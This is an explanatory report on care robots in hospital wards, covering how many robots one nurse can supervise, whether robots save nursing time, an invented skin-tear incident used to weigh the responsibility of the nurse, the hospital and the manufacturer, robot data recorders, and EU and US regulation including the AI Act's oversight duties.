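Delivery trials like this can show how often a robot needs help, who provides it and whether staff keep using the robot after the novelty wears off. A contact robot would probably bring similar problems with doors, divided responsibilities and extra steps. But delivery trials reveal little about whether staff can help in time, because a delivery robot stuck at a lift can wait half an hour without hurting anyone. They also cannot show whether a nurse would notice that a robot had a bad grip on a patient's leg.

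### Can the supervisor work from another room?

A remote supervisor could spare the bedside nurse some interruptions. But in experiments with IONA, the medicine-fetching robot from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, remote operators missed the time limit for nearly half of the robot's problems, even though each had only one robot to supervise and a Sudoku to solve. An operator with several robots would presumably do worse, unless the robots became much better at explaining what had gone wrong.

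The participants' steady rate of solving Sudokus did not show how much repair work each of them did. A hospital that counted only finished tasks might likewise conclude that supervising a robot does not disrupt a nurse's work. It would also need to record interruptions and how long a nurse takes to resume her work after each one.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Engineers estimate this number from two times. The neglect time, NT, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, IT, is how long a person needs for each intervention. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the resulting number of robots the fan-out:

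fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs help for 1 minute. Each robot occupies its supervisor for one minute in ten, so she can supervise ten robots. This estimate depends heavily on how long the help takes. IONA's remote operators are estimated to need 40 to 90 seconds. If the robots still run unattended for 9 minutes, the number she can supervise ranges from 14.5 at 40 seconds to 7 at 90 seconds.

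The formula works only if the robots need help one at a time. In practice, one may need help while the supervisor is still busy with another. The next table uses a standard model from queueing theory, in which both times vary at random but still average 9 minutes and 1 minute.

| Robots per supervisor | Requests that find her busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6 seconds |
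| 3 | 20% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 39% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 78% | 2 minutes |

With ten robots, nearly four requests in five have to wait. Some waits are also longer than the average. If the hospital's wireless network fails and all ten robots request help at the same time, the last one waits 9 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) therefore added waiting times to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, their study of drone supervision. These include the time a machine loses before its operator notices that it needs help.

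The longest likely wait is a better basis than the average for staffing robots that touch patients. A robot carrying linen can wait 2 minutes for its supervisor, but a patient whose leg is in a painful position should not have to. Even three robots per supervisor may be too many, because one request in five comes while the supervisor is busy and then waits just over a minute on average.

The formula also assumes that the supervisor has no other work. Each robot in the example needs six minutes of attention an hour. A bedside nurse who can spare that much time could therefore supervise one robot, if it needed her only when her hands were free.

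In the Munich intensive-care units, a nurse had to stay while VEMOTION moved the patient's legs. The robot's neglect time (how long it can run unattended) was therefore effectively zero, and its fan-out (how many robots one person can supervise) was one. Most sessions occupied two people, although Joerger and colleagues mention the hope that physiotherapists could supervise several patients during robot-assisted training.

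### Do robots free nurses' time or add new work?

Supporters argue that robots take over errands and heavy work, leaving nurses more time for patients. Some measurements support parts of this argument. The pharmacy staff in Delaware made fewer trips, and the routine users in Munich usually ran a session alone. Robots can also reduce physical strain without saving time, as the back-washing experiment in Oldenburg and the shoulder postures in Munich suggest. The larger claims about saving time mostly rest on forecasts, such as the nurses' guesses about wound records and Neura's projection of 1,300 hours a year for its transport vehicle.

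The opposing argument is that supervising a robot is work that hospitals tend not to count. This argument has stronger support from direct observation. VEMOTION sessions took three times as long as manual sessions, and someone had to cover the nurse's other patient.

In Delaware, some of the uncounted work fell on the attendants. The robots averaged about 39 deliveries a day over the whole trial, so even one attendant working seven hours a day would have spent nearly 11 minutes per delivery. The true figure was probably lower by 2024, because deliveries had increased. The robots covered about 275 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in four minutes. An employee carrying the items would also have to walk back and might have left more skilled work to do it, so the robots did not necessarily waste time, but a hospital has to count the attendants' hours before it claims a saving.

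ChristianaCare acknowledges that it cannot say exactly how much time nurses gained, because it did not measure how long they spent on errands before the robots arrived. Estimates of the time spent on such work also vary. The German ward-robot project reported by idw puts logistics at about 15 per cent of nurses' working time, while ChristianaCare cites research in which nurses spent up to 33 per cent of a shift "hunting and gathering" supplies.

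Whether a robot saves a nurse time can depend on how much of her shift she spends on errands. Suppose a robot takes over half of her errands, but she spends six minutes an hour attending to it, or 48 minutes in an eight-hour shift. If errands take up 15 per cent of the shift, the robot saves her 36 minutes of errands and she loses 12 minutes overall. If they take up 33 per cent, it saves her 79 minutes and she gains 31.

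Schneider and colleagues point out that counting minutes also misses how nurses observe patients while doing other tasks. If a robot takes over a task and the nurse has to make a separate visit to check on the patient, that visit should be counted too.

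## Who is accountable when a patient is hurt, and how can anyone tell?

A nurse who cannot watch a robot all the time may still have to answer for what it does. The next example, which again involves the man with the calf wound, shows how hard it can be to decide how much responsibility she should bear. The incident and its figures are invented.

At 2.10 one morning, the robot arm's manufacturer installs a software update over the hospital's network. The old version stopped the arm if the cradle dragged along the patient's skin with a force of more than 15 newtons. Hospitals had complained about needless stops, so the new version raises the limit to 30. In its notice to the hospital's technical department, the manufacturer mentions only "smoother lowering", and nobody tells the ward.

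At 10.28 the arm takes the man's leg so that the nurse can clean the wound. He has taken steroid tablets for years, and his skin is thin. A few minutes later she lets the trainee direct one step, lowering the leg by up to 5 centimetres. He asks the robot for 5 centimetres, the robot displays the plan, and the nurse approves it with a foot pedal.

The cradle moves straight down while the leg swings around the hip, so the skin has to slide about a centimetre across the padding, but it is damp and sticks. The drag passes 15 newtons and the arm keeps going. The man cries out, and the trainee presses stop four seconds after the arm began to move. By then a flap of skin 3 centimetres long has torn loose.

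### What did each party know, control and promise?

| Party | What it knew | What it could control | What it had undertaken to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | His instructions, but not the update or the steroids | The request for 5 centimetres; the stop button | Carry out one step and watch the man's face and heel |
| Bedside nurse | The thin skin and the displayed plan, but not the new limit | The approval; the check of the skin beforehand | Care for this patient and supervise the trainee |
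| Hospital | That an update was coming; how many nurses were on duty | Whether to test the update, delay it or tell the wards | Provide safe equipment, training and enough staff |
| Manufacturer | Both limits, and the tests behind them | The limit and the wording of the notice | Design a safe machine and warn of its dangers |

The trainee has the least to answer for. He stayed within his instructions and pressed stop as soon as the man cried out.

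The nurse's responsibility is harder to judge. She knew about the thin skin, and she could have checked whether it slid freely before she approved the movement. If the hospital had taught her to do this, she skipped a step. But she had seen the arm make the same movement safely before, and the protection she relied on had changed overnight.

The hospital let the update reach a ward without testing it or asking what "smoother" meant. Only the manufacturer's engineers knew that they had doubled the permitted drag.

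Shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 per cent. Even if the nurse should have checked the skin, the manufacturer has just as much to explain. An inquiry that looks for the one person at fault will probably stop at the first mistake it finds, and mistakes at the bedside are the easiest to find.

### Whom do nurses expect to be blamed?

Some nurses expect to take the blame themselves. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive-care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented situations, including one in which a robot helps to mobilise a patient. They saw the authority to make a decision as inseparable from accountability for it. One wanted a robot to ask her before it acted, so that she could answer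 "Do it" or "Do not do it".

Another nurse said that if nurses followed an AI system's recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, "the fault is ours. We cannot blame AI." He was talking about advice, which a nurse can check against the patient's condition before acting on it. A nurse can't check a force limit inside a robot this way, so his rule doesn't easily apply to the case of the torn skin. The nurses were also mostly imagining these situations, since 35 of the 38 had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care.

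For *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses on general wards of a public hospital in Singapore in 2023 and 2024. All were women aged 21 to 32, and none had regularly worked with a robot. They assumed that supervising a robot would be their job. One said, "You still need to check the robot because it is about patient safety", and another thought nurses should know how to override a malfunctioning robot.

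Tan and colleagues call on the hospital to set clear limits on the robot's tasks, establish procedures for breakdowns, create a system for reporting incidents, and assign fixed responsibility for maintenance. A rule about who tells the ward of software changes might have prevented the injury in the invented incident.

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a larger and more varied group of 298 people with a background in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched short videos of four kinds of robot and could add comments. One asked, "Who takes the blame?" about a robot that brings the wrong drugs to the wrong room. Another wondered whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot that helps patients into bed malfunctioned. Participants in the United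 States raised accountability more often than those in Mexico and Chile. The survey recruited participants through a recruitment website and measured only their reactions to the videos.

In an earlier study, *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?*, El-Gazar, Abdelhafez and colleagues (2024) found similar uncertainty when they interviewed 16 nurses in Port Said, Egypt. Eleven were unsure how nurses and robots would divide the work and who would be accountable for a robot's errors. They thought the nurse overseeing the robot might be accountable.

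All four studies record expectations, so they cannot show whom hospitals actually blame after a robot injures someone. The Istanbul nurses did not spell it out, but their principle that accountability follows authority implies that the people who set the force limit should answer for their decisions, just as a nurse should answer for hers.

### Can a nurse delegate a task to a robot?

Professional accountability means that a nurse has to justify her practice to the patient, her employer and the body that licenses her. That body can restrict or withdraw her licence. Most software engineers hold no such licence, so the nurse risks a penalty that the people who changed the limit do not.

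In its 2021 code of ethics, the International Council of Nurses holds nurses personally accountable for their practice and expects them to use professional judgement when they delegate. The council specifically mentions care robots, and asks nurses to ensure that such devices support human relationships and do not replace them. The American Nurses Association states in its code, revised in 2025, that nurses' authority over nursing practice comes with accountability for it.

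The 2015 edition of the American code added that nurses are accountable for their practice even when a system or technology fails. Because the sentence is about the nurse's practice, the more natural reading is that she is accountable for what she does when the robot fails, such as taking hold of the leg and treating the tear, while whoever caused the failure is accountable for it. A hospital could read the sentence more broadly, as making the nurse answer for the machine.

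The American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing published joint guidelines on delegation in 2019. They list five things the nurse has to get right: the task, the circumstances, the person, the instructions and the supervision. The nurse keeps clinical judgement and overall accountability for the patient, while the person who accepts the task becomes responsible for carrying it out.

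Holding a leg still could be a suitable task for a robot, at least if the patient has healthy skin. But the robot fails the "right person" test, because the guidelines require a person who is competent and accepts the task. A nursing assistant who has never held a leg with skin like this can say so and refuse, whereas a robot carries out any request that passes its programmed checks, and nothing it displays amounts to a promise. Supervision is also a problem, since a nurse busy with a wound cannot catch a fault that develops in two seconds.

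It is therefore more accurate to say that the nurse uses the robot than that she delegates to it. When she delegates to an assistant, the assistant takes on part of the responsibility for any mistake. With a robot, nobody at the bedside takes on that part, and a hospital may assume it falls to her. It makes more sense to assign it to the manufacturer and the hospital, which decided how the robot would behave and whether it was fit for the ward.

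Nurses have always used equipment, and they are accountable for faults they can see. A nurse who hangs a patient in a torn sling, for example, can't blame the hoist. The same reasoning fits a robot arm that she guides by hand, because the arm does little that she hasn't just told it to do. It fits less well when the arm follows a plan or its own program, since its behaviour then depends on settings that she can neither see nor feel.

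### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can be held responsible for the harm some machines cause. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. A machine that learns while in use comes to follow rules that its makers did not write and that neither they nor its operator can fully predict. When such a machine hurts someone, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

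The best reply is that makers can be accountable for a harm they did not foresee. A company that releases a machine knowing that its behaviour may drift can be held accountable for that choice, much as a dog's owner is for a bite he did not expect. Daniel Tigard argues in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021) that our ordinary ways of demanding explanations and amends are flexible enough for such cases. But if everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something bizarre, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the patient would still be owed an explanation and help.

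The invented incident has no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes, because engineers chose the 30-newton figure. His argument would be stronger if the arm had learned from 200 earlier patients that it could ignore a little drag, though even then somebody would have decided to let it learn on patients.

Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will too readily find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers, but the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

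A later accident supports Elish's idea but also shows its limits. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers inadequately. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against the company. This outcome seems to fit the metaphor of a crumple zone, although the driver had also neglected her one task. The person nearest to an accident is sometimes at fault, and investigators cannot use the metaphor to determine when. It is still a reason for them to keep looking for other causes after they have found a mistake by the operator.

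A third theory is meant to prevent both problems. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

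The incident meets neither condition. Everyone had a reason to protect the man's thin skin, but the arm would have dragged on any skin with up to 30 newtons. Tracing fails because no one person had both the necessary understanding and the sense of responsibility. The engineers understood the force limit but did not know who the patient was or how fragile his skin had become. The nurse accepted responsibility for him but did not know the limit.

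The strongest criticism of this theory is that a hospital can meet the second condition on paper. It can send the nurse on a short course and have her sign a form saying that she understands the robot, making her the scapegoat that Elish describes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that signing a form doesn't prove she understands the robot, but they would then have to say how much a nurse must understand about a machine with thousands of settings. Nobody has a good measure of that. A modest test would be to ask her what the arm will do if the skin sticks. If she cannot know the answer, she does not have the control that the form implies.

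### When is it fair to say that the nurse remains responsible?

It is sensible for hospitals to say that the nurse remains responsible, because a patient needs one person to turn to. Without this rule, the ward, the technical department and the manufacturer could each refer the patient to the others. The rule is also a reminder to nurses that they must still look at the patient when a robot is present.

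It is fair if it refers to duties she can fulfil. After the tear, she has to treat the wound, tell the man what happened, report the incident and explain her own decisions. She owes him this whether or not she did anything wrong, and her explanation may show that the fault lay elsewhere.

Blaming her is a further step and requires more. She must have been able to know about the danger, to do something about it in time, and to refuse the movement. Small changes to the story alter the answer:

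- If she saw the skin sticking to the cradle and approved the movement anyway, she deserves much of the blame.
- If the hospital had told her about the new limit and trained her to loosen the skin first, her omission is a real mistake, though the manufacturer still has to defend the limit.
- If she knew nothing of the update and the skin looked normal, blaming her would be unfair. The drag reached 15 newtons two seconds after the arm started to move, too soon for her to catch the leg.

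Being able to refuse is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Suppose the hospital had assigned only one nurse to the dressing because the robot would hold the leg. If she refused the robot, the wound would stay undressed until a colleague was free. Her approval is then weak evidence that she thought the movement was safe. The same is true if she approves 40 movements in a shift and a manager complains whenever she takes more than a few seconds to decide.

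Blaming people for harm they had no power to prevent is also bad for safety. Disciplining this nurse would leave the limit at 30 newtons for the next patient. It would also give her and her colleagues a reason not to report smaller injuries, and the hospital needs those reports as warnings.

### What would a robot's black box record?

All of these judgements depend on facts that people at a bedside may remember differently. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, a later text from their project at UWE Bristol, argues that the law should require one in every robot.

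*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea of a data recorder into a draft technical standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, the commands sent to each motor, what the motor did, and ideally the reason for each decision. Every record carries the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot disturb the robot.

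The draft would need additions for a contact robot. The only robot data it requires are the time and a checksum. It has a field for touch sensors but none for the control mode, approvals or the person in command, though manufacturers may define extra fields. For basic information about the robot, it requires the name of a person responsible for it but not its version number. The recorder keeps only one record of this information, so if an update overwrote the version number, an investigator might see the robot's current software version but not the earlier one.

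The checksum is a number calculated from a record's contents, so a damaged record no longer matches it. The draft proposes a non-cryptographic method, which reveals accidental damage but gives little protection against deliberate changes, because whoever alters a record can calculate a new checksum. This is a serious weakness when the manufacturer or the hospital stores the log and is also a party to the dispute. Digital signatures and a second copy held by someone independent would help.

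Researchers in Munich and Graz have built a recorder for GARMI, a Munich research robot meant to help older people, for instance with rehabilitation exercises. According to Medical Xpress' *More transparency needed in human-robot interactions in nursing care, researchers say* (2024), a university press text, the recorder logs every interaction and turns it into a virtual, anonymised replay, so the people affected can follow what happened without reading columns of numbers. The text presents the recorder as a way to understand accidents but gives no example of anyone using it to reconstruct one.

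### What could investigators reconstruct?

The best evidence on whether investigators can work out a robot's part in an accident comes from staged accidents. On 15 July 2022, Winfield and Jirotka's project had five volunteers act out an accident with a care robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot, a wheeled humanoid called Pepper, followed a fixed program. Two investigators, one an expert in accidents and the other in robot safety, then inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's log. RoboTIPS (2025), the project's news page, reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part.

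The organisers could check this answer because they had written the robot's program. But no second team investigated the same accident without the log, so it is unclear how much the log helped. Good interviews alone might have led to the same conclusion.

A later exercise shows more clearly what investigators can and cannot prove from a log. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents staged in a mock warehouse in February 2024. One volunteer, "Paul", wore a motorised exoskeleton, a frame that helps the arms to lift. In the first accident, Paul scuffles with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. In the second, Paul lifts boxes alone, against his manager's advice, and someone finds him unconscious on the floor.

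The investigators were confident about the cause of the second accident. Paul said that the exoskeleton had locked his arms and stopped him from raising his hands to protect his face. Every value in the log fell to zero at that moment, which the investigators took as proof of a complete loss of power. They were right, since the organisers had cut the power on purpose. In a real case, a row of zeros could also mean that the connection to the recorder had failed. Here, Paul's testimony made a loss of power much more likely.

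After the first accident, Mike said Paul had pushed him, which Paul denied. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which supported Paul's account. But an unplanned minor fault had stopped the sensors that measure the wearer's muscle activity from recording that day, so the investigators could not be sure whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped.

The missing muscle data were needed to establish what a person had done, which is also what people argue about at a bedside. The investigators recommended an alarm to tell the wearer when these sensors fail. A bedside robot could likewise be designed not to start a new movement while its recorder isn't working, as long as it keeps holding any limb it is already supporting.

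### A minimal log for the torn skin

The log for the invented incident would need at least the following. "Load" is the weight of the leg on the cradle and "drag" is the sideways force on the skin, both in newtons.

| Time | Operator | Control mode | Command, approval or event | Load | Drag | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02.10.00 | None | Off | Update from 4.1; drag limit raised from 15 to 30 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
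| 10.28.05 | Nurse | Approved plan | Nurse approves plan 1: hold leg until 10.40 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 10.28.40 | Nurse | Approved plan | Nurse confirms that she has let go | 63 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 10.34.30 | Nurse | Approved plan | Nurse lets trainee lower leg by up to 5 cm before 10.36.30 | 63 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 10.35.10 | Trainee | Approved plan | Trainee requests 5 cm; robot displays plan 2 | 63 | 4 | 4.2 |
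| 10.35.16 | Trainee | Approved plan | Nurse approves plan 2: path and final height | 63 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 10.35.18 | Trainee | Approved plan | Arm starts to move | 63 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10.35.20 | Trainee | Approved plan | Drag reaches the old limit | 61 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 10.35.21 | Trainee | Approved plan | Highest recorded drag | 58 | 22 | 4.2 |
| 10.35.22 | Trainee | Stopped | Trainee presses stop | 60 | 19 | 4.2 |

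This would settle several disputes by showing that the trainee stayed within his limits of 5 centimetres and two minutes, that the plan the nurse saw when she approved the path and height did not mention drag, and that the arm kept moving for two seconds after the old software would have stopped it. Without the first row, an investigator would see only that the arm stayed within its limit while two people gave it instructions, and might conclude that the people had made the mistake.

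The log does not prove that the update caused the tear. The skin may have torn at 12 newtons, in which case the old limit was also too high. A tear might show up as a sudden drop in drag, but only if the robot measures often enough. The exoskeleton's recorder saved its values once a second, which is too slow to catch a tear that takes a fraction of a second. Recording faster would take little storage, since ten measurements saved 100 times a second at 4 bytes each fill about 350 megabytes a day.

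Other facts are missing from the log. It records that the nurse pressed the pedal six seconds after the plan appeared, but not whether she was looking at the screen or the wound. It also doesn't record what she told the trainee about the man's skin, or whether the skin was already damaged when she took off the old dressing. To establish these facts, an investigator needs interviews soon after the event, the nursing notes and, with the man's consent, a photograph of the leg taken before the dressing change. A copy of what the screen displayed would also help, because the plan number is little use for reconstructing it once the software has changed again.

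Under the draft standard, the recorder also overwrites its oldest data when its storage is full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and some car recorders only 30 seconds. Those periods suit crashes, which people notice immediately, but a skin tear under a bandage may go unnoticed for two days, until the next dressing change. A bedside robot should therefore keep its force and approval data for several weeks, and lock the data as soon as anyone presses stop or reports an injury.

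### Who should be able to read it?

A record complete enough to explain every accident would also expose the patient and the staff. Video of a half-undressed man reveals far more about him than force readings do. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports a trial audit of GARMI, a robot whose vision system collects facial expressions, gestures and body position, and breaks off an exercise if a patient's face suggests pain. An investigator would want the same kind of data to find out whether the man with the calf wound had grimaced before he cried out. The audit called for proof that the system complies with European data protection law.

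An anonymised replay like GARMI's protects the patient's identity from strangers, but less so from people who know the ward, because they can work out who the faceless figure in the bed is from the time and the room. The log also cannot be wholly anonymous if it has to show who gave which command. It could store codes instead of names, with the list matching codes to names kept separately and opened only for an investigation.

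For most injuries of this kind, an investigator would learn more from records of the forces, control modes and approvals than from video. It seems reasonable to store those records continuously and to save video only for the minute or so before a stop, and only if the patient agrees. Some questions would then remain unanswered, but that is better than filming every patient during intimate care for the sake of a rare accident.

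Staff also have reason to worry about the log, which shows how long each nurse takes to approve a plan, how often they stop the robot and how many dressings they change in a shift. A manager could use it to rank nurses by speed. Nurses would then have a reason to approve plans faster and stop the robot less often, which would make the ward more dangerous. A hospital can reduce this risk by banning the log's use in performance reviews and recording who opens it. The nurse and the patient should be able to read the entries about an incident as soon as the hospital and the manufacturer can.

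It is best to agree on such rules before the robot arrives. In *READY?*, Lienenbrink, Behrens and colleagues developed a four-hour workshop in which care institutions discuss whether and how to use robots, including questions about privacy and law. They tested it in four institutions in 2023. At the hospital among them, the participants included managers, technicians, staff representatives, a data protection officer and a member of the ethics committee. They assessed only the discussion itself, so it is unknown whether such workshops lead to better rules.

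Even a log with good privacy protection is biased towards what people do at the bedside, because that is where the buttons are. In the table above, the nurse or the trainee is the operator in nine of the ten rows, and none lists the engineer who raised the limit or the manager who let the update through. An investigator who uses only the robot's data will tend to find fault with the nurse. To avoid this, the hospital has to keep other records with the same care: the manufacturer's notice, the tests that justified the 30-newton limit, the name of the person who accepted the update, and the duty roster that shows whether anyone else could have held the leg.

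## What does the law require before use and after harm?

In the invented case of the torn skin, safety law determines what the manufacturer must prove and what the hospital must arrange before the robot arm reaches a ward. After the injury, reporting rules determine which authorities learn of it, and liability law determines who compensates the man. The European Union and the United States have different rules at both stages, and several of the European rules change between December 2026 and August 2028.

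### Medical device, machine or both?

EU and US law both start from a product's intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer claims for it in labels, instructions and advertising. In EU law, a medical device is a product meant for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease, injury or disability. US law uses a similar definition but also includes products meant to affect the structure or function of the body.

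A Moxi robot that brings linen has no medical purpose. The EU regulates it as a machine, and in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not cover it. The same applies when the robot carries medicines, because transporting them does not count as treatment.

The robot arm that holds up a leg is harder to classify because it does not treat the wound. But it supports an injured person's body during treatment, as a hoist or hospital bed does, and both legal systems regulate patient hoists as medical devices. The arm's maker would therefore probably have to treat it as one too. The arm is also a machine that can crush or trap people, and the EU requires such medical devices to meet the safety requirements for machinery wherever these are more specific than the medical device rules.

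Two robots with the same body can fall under different laws, depending on what they are sold for. Helga, the prototype in the Munich children's hospital, has the body of a restaurant robot. It would be a medical device if a company sold it for checking the pupils of children with concussion, but not if a company sold it for carrying trays. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch observed in 2021 that healthcare robots often move between medical device law and the standard for personal care robots. They called for clearer categories so that nobody repurposes such robots without appropriate safeguards.

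### What does the EU require of the manufacturer?

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Every manufacturer must analyse the risks, reduce them as far as possible, evaluate clinical evidence and keep monitoring the device after selling it. For Class IIa and above, a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products, must also examine the device. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer itself declares that it has met the requirements.

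EU classification guidance puts powered hospital beds and patient hoists in Class I. A robotic arm that only holds a leg could also be in Class I, but a robot like VEMOTION, which moves patients' legs as a treatment, more plausibly belongs in Class IIa or higher. The two robot classifications are inferences from the rules, and a manufacturer's exact claims could change them.

The European Union regulates machinery separately, under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. A correction moved its start date to 20 January 2027 from 14 January, the date many older guides give, as a table from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurance (DGUV), manufacturers must apply only the old directive until 19 January and only the new regulation from the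 next day.

Several of its requirements address problems at the bedside:

- If a machine has more than one control position, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. The same principle underlies the invented table of rights, in which one person commands and anyone may stop.
- The selected control mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop.
- A machine designed to operate with some autonomy and to change its own behaviour must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. The Oldenburg nurses lacked this information when they could not predict the arm's path.
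- The machine must be able to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

The last requirement would preserve a record of the change from version 4.1 to 4.2 in the invented case. But the record is meant for authorities checking whether the machine complies, so the requirement gives the patient no right to see it.

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but a European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A delivery robot that stops by a fixed rule when its laser scanner detects a person is outside this category. If a neural network controls when the robot stops, the robot may fall within it, though the wording could be read to exclude a network that no longer learns after leaving the factory.

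### How did the Digital Omnibus change the AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. AI in a product is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical device regulators, says in non-binding guidance that AI in a device of Class IIa or higher is high-risk. AI in an ordinary Class I device is not, and neither is AI in a device that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption.

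If the leg-holding arm belongs in Class I, the AI Act's high-risk rules therefore do not apply to its AI, even though its software can make the arm tear a patient's skin. The guidance also states that the AI Act does not raise a device's class, so a manufacturer could make the arm much more autonomous without automatically bringing it under stricter rules.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, now treats medical devices separately from machinery. It also postpones the high-risk duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

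Medical devices stay fully within the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published that December, would also have changed how the Act lists medical devices. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that this change would have made most of the Act inapplicable to them, and that the Council and Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to leave it out of the Omnibus. However, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit some of the manufacturer's duties under the Act, including those on human oversight. This power does not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26.

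The Omnibus stopped nearly all of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, logging and incident reports, but the Omnibus does not list Article 26 among the provisions to carry over. A robot that is both a machine and a medical device is assessed as a medical device, so the most natural reading is that the AI Act still applies to it directly.

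| | Delivery robot | Leg-holding arm, if Class I | Leg-exercising robot, if Class IIa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main EU safety law | Machinery Regulation | Medical Device Regulation, plus machinery requirements | Medical Device Regulation, plus machinery requirements |
| Outside assessment | Only in the listed categories | Normally no | Yes |
| High-risk AI rules for the maker | Through machinery law by August 2028, if the AI is high-risk | No | From August 2028 |
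| Hospital's duties under Article 26 | No | No | From August 2028 |

A manufacturer cannot avoid the rules merely by calling its software a convenience. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, software meant solely for user assistance or efficiency has no safety function. But the amended law treats such software as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. Software that plans how to lower an injured leg clearly meets that test.

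The law leaves a larger gap for robots already on the market. The high-risk duties will apply to robots sold before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which may affect some public hospitals.

### What must a hospital arrange under Articles 14 and 26?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of the robot, so it mainly binds the manufacturer. The amended text, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), decide not to use it, override it and stop it safely.

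A display that said only "lowering by 5 cm" would be hard to defend under this article. The nurse could refuse the plan, but she could not know that the arm would now allow twice as much drag on the skin. The manufacturer could show her only the changes that affect what she has to check, such as "may pull harder on skin than before", so that she would not have to monitor thousands of settings.

Article 26 places duties on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the AI under its own authority. On a ward, this is normally the hospital. MDCG warns against equating the deployer with the user in medical device law, which includes any healthcare professional who uses the device. A nurse is a user, but that does not make her answerable for the hospital's duties under Article 26.

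According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also has to:

- follow the instructions for use and monitor how the robot works
- inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the robot presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions
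- report serious incidents immediately
- keep automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work.

If a manager complains that a nurse refused the robot, she can cite the word "authority" in Article 26, because she has no real authority over the robot unless she can refuse it. "Support" could plausibly include a colleague to hold the patient's leg when she refuses. But Article 26 sets no staffing ratio and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. It also does not settle whether a nurse can count as the robot's supervisor while she is cleaning a wound.

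*Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a related objection, that the Act's focus on manufacturers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This objection applies well to the bedside, because making a nurse aware that people trust machines too much does not give her time to look up from the wound.

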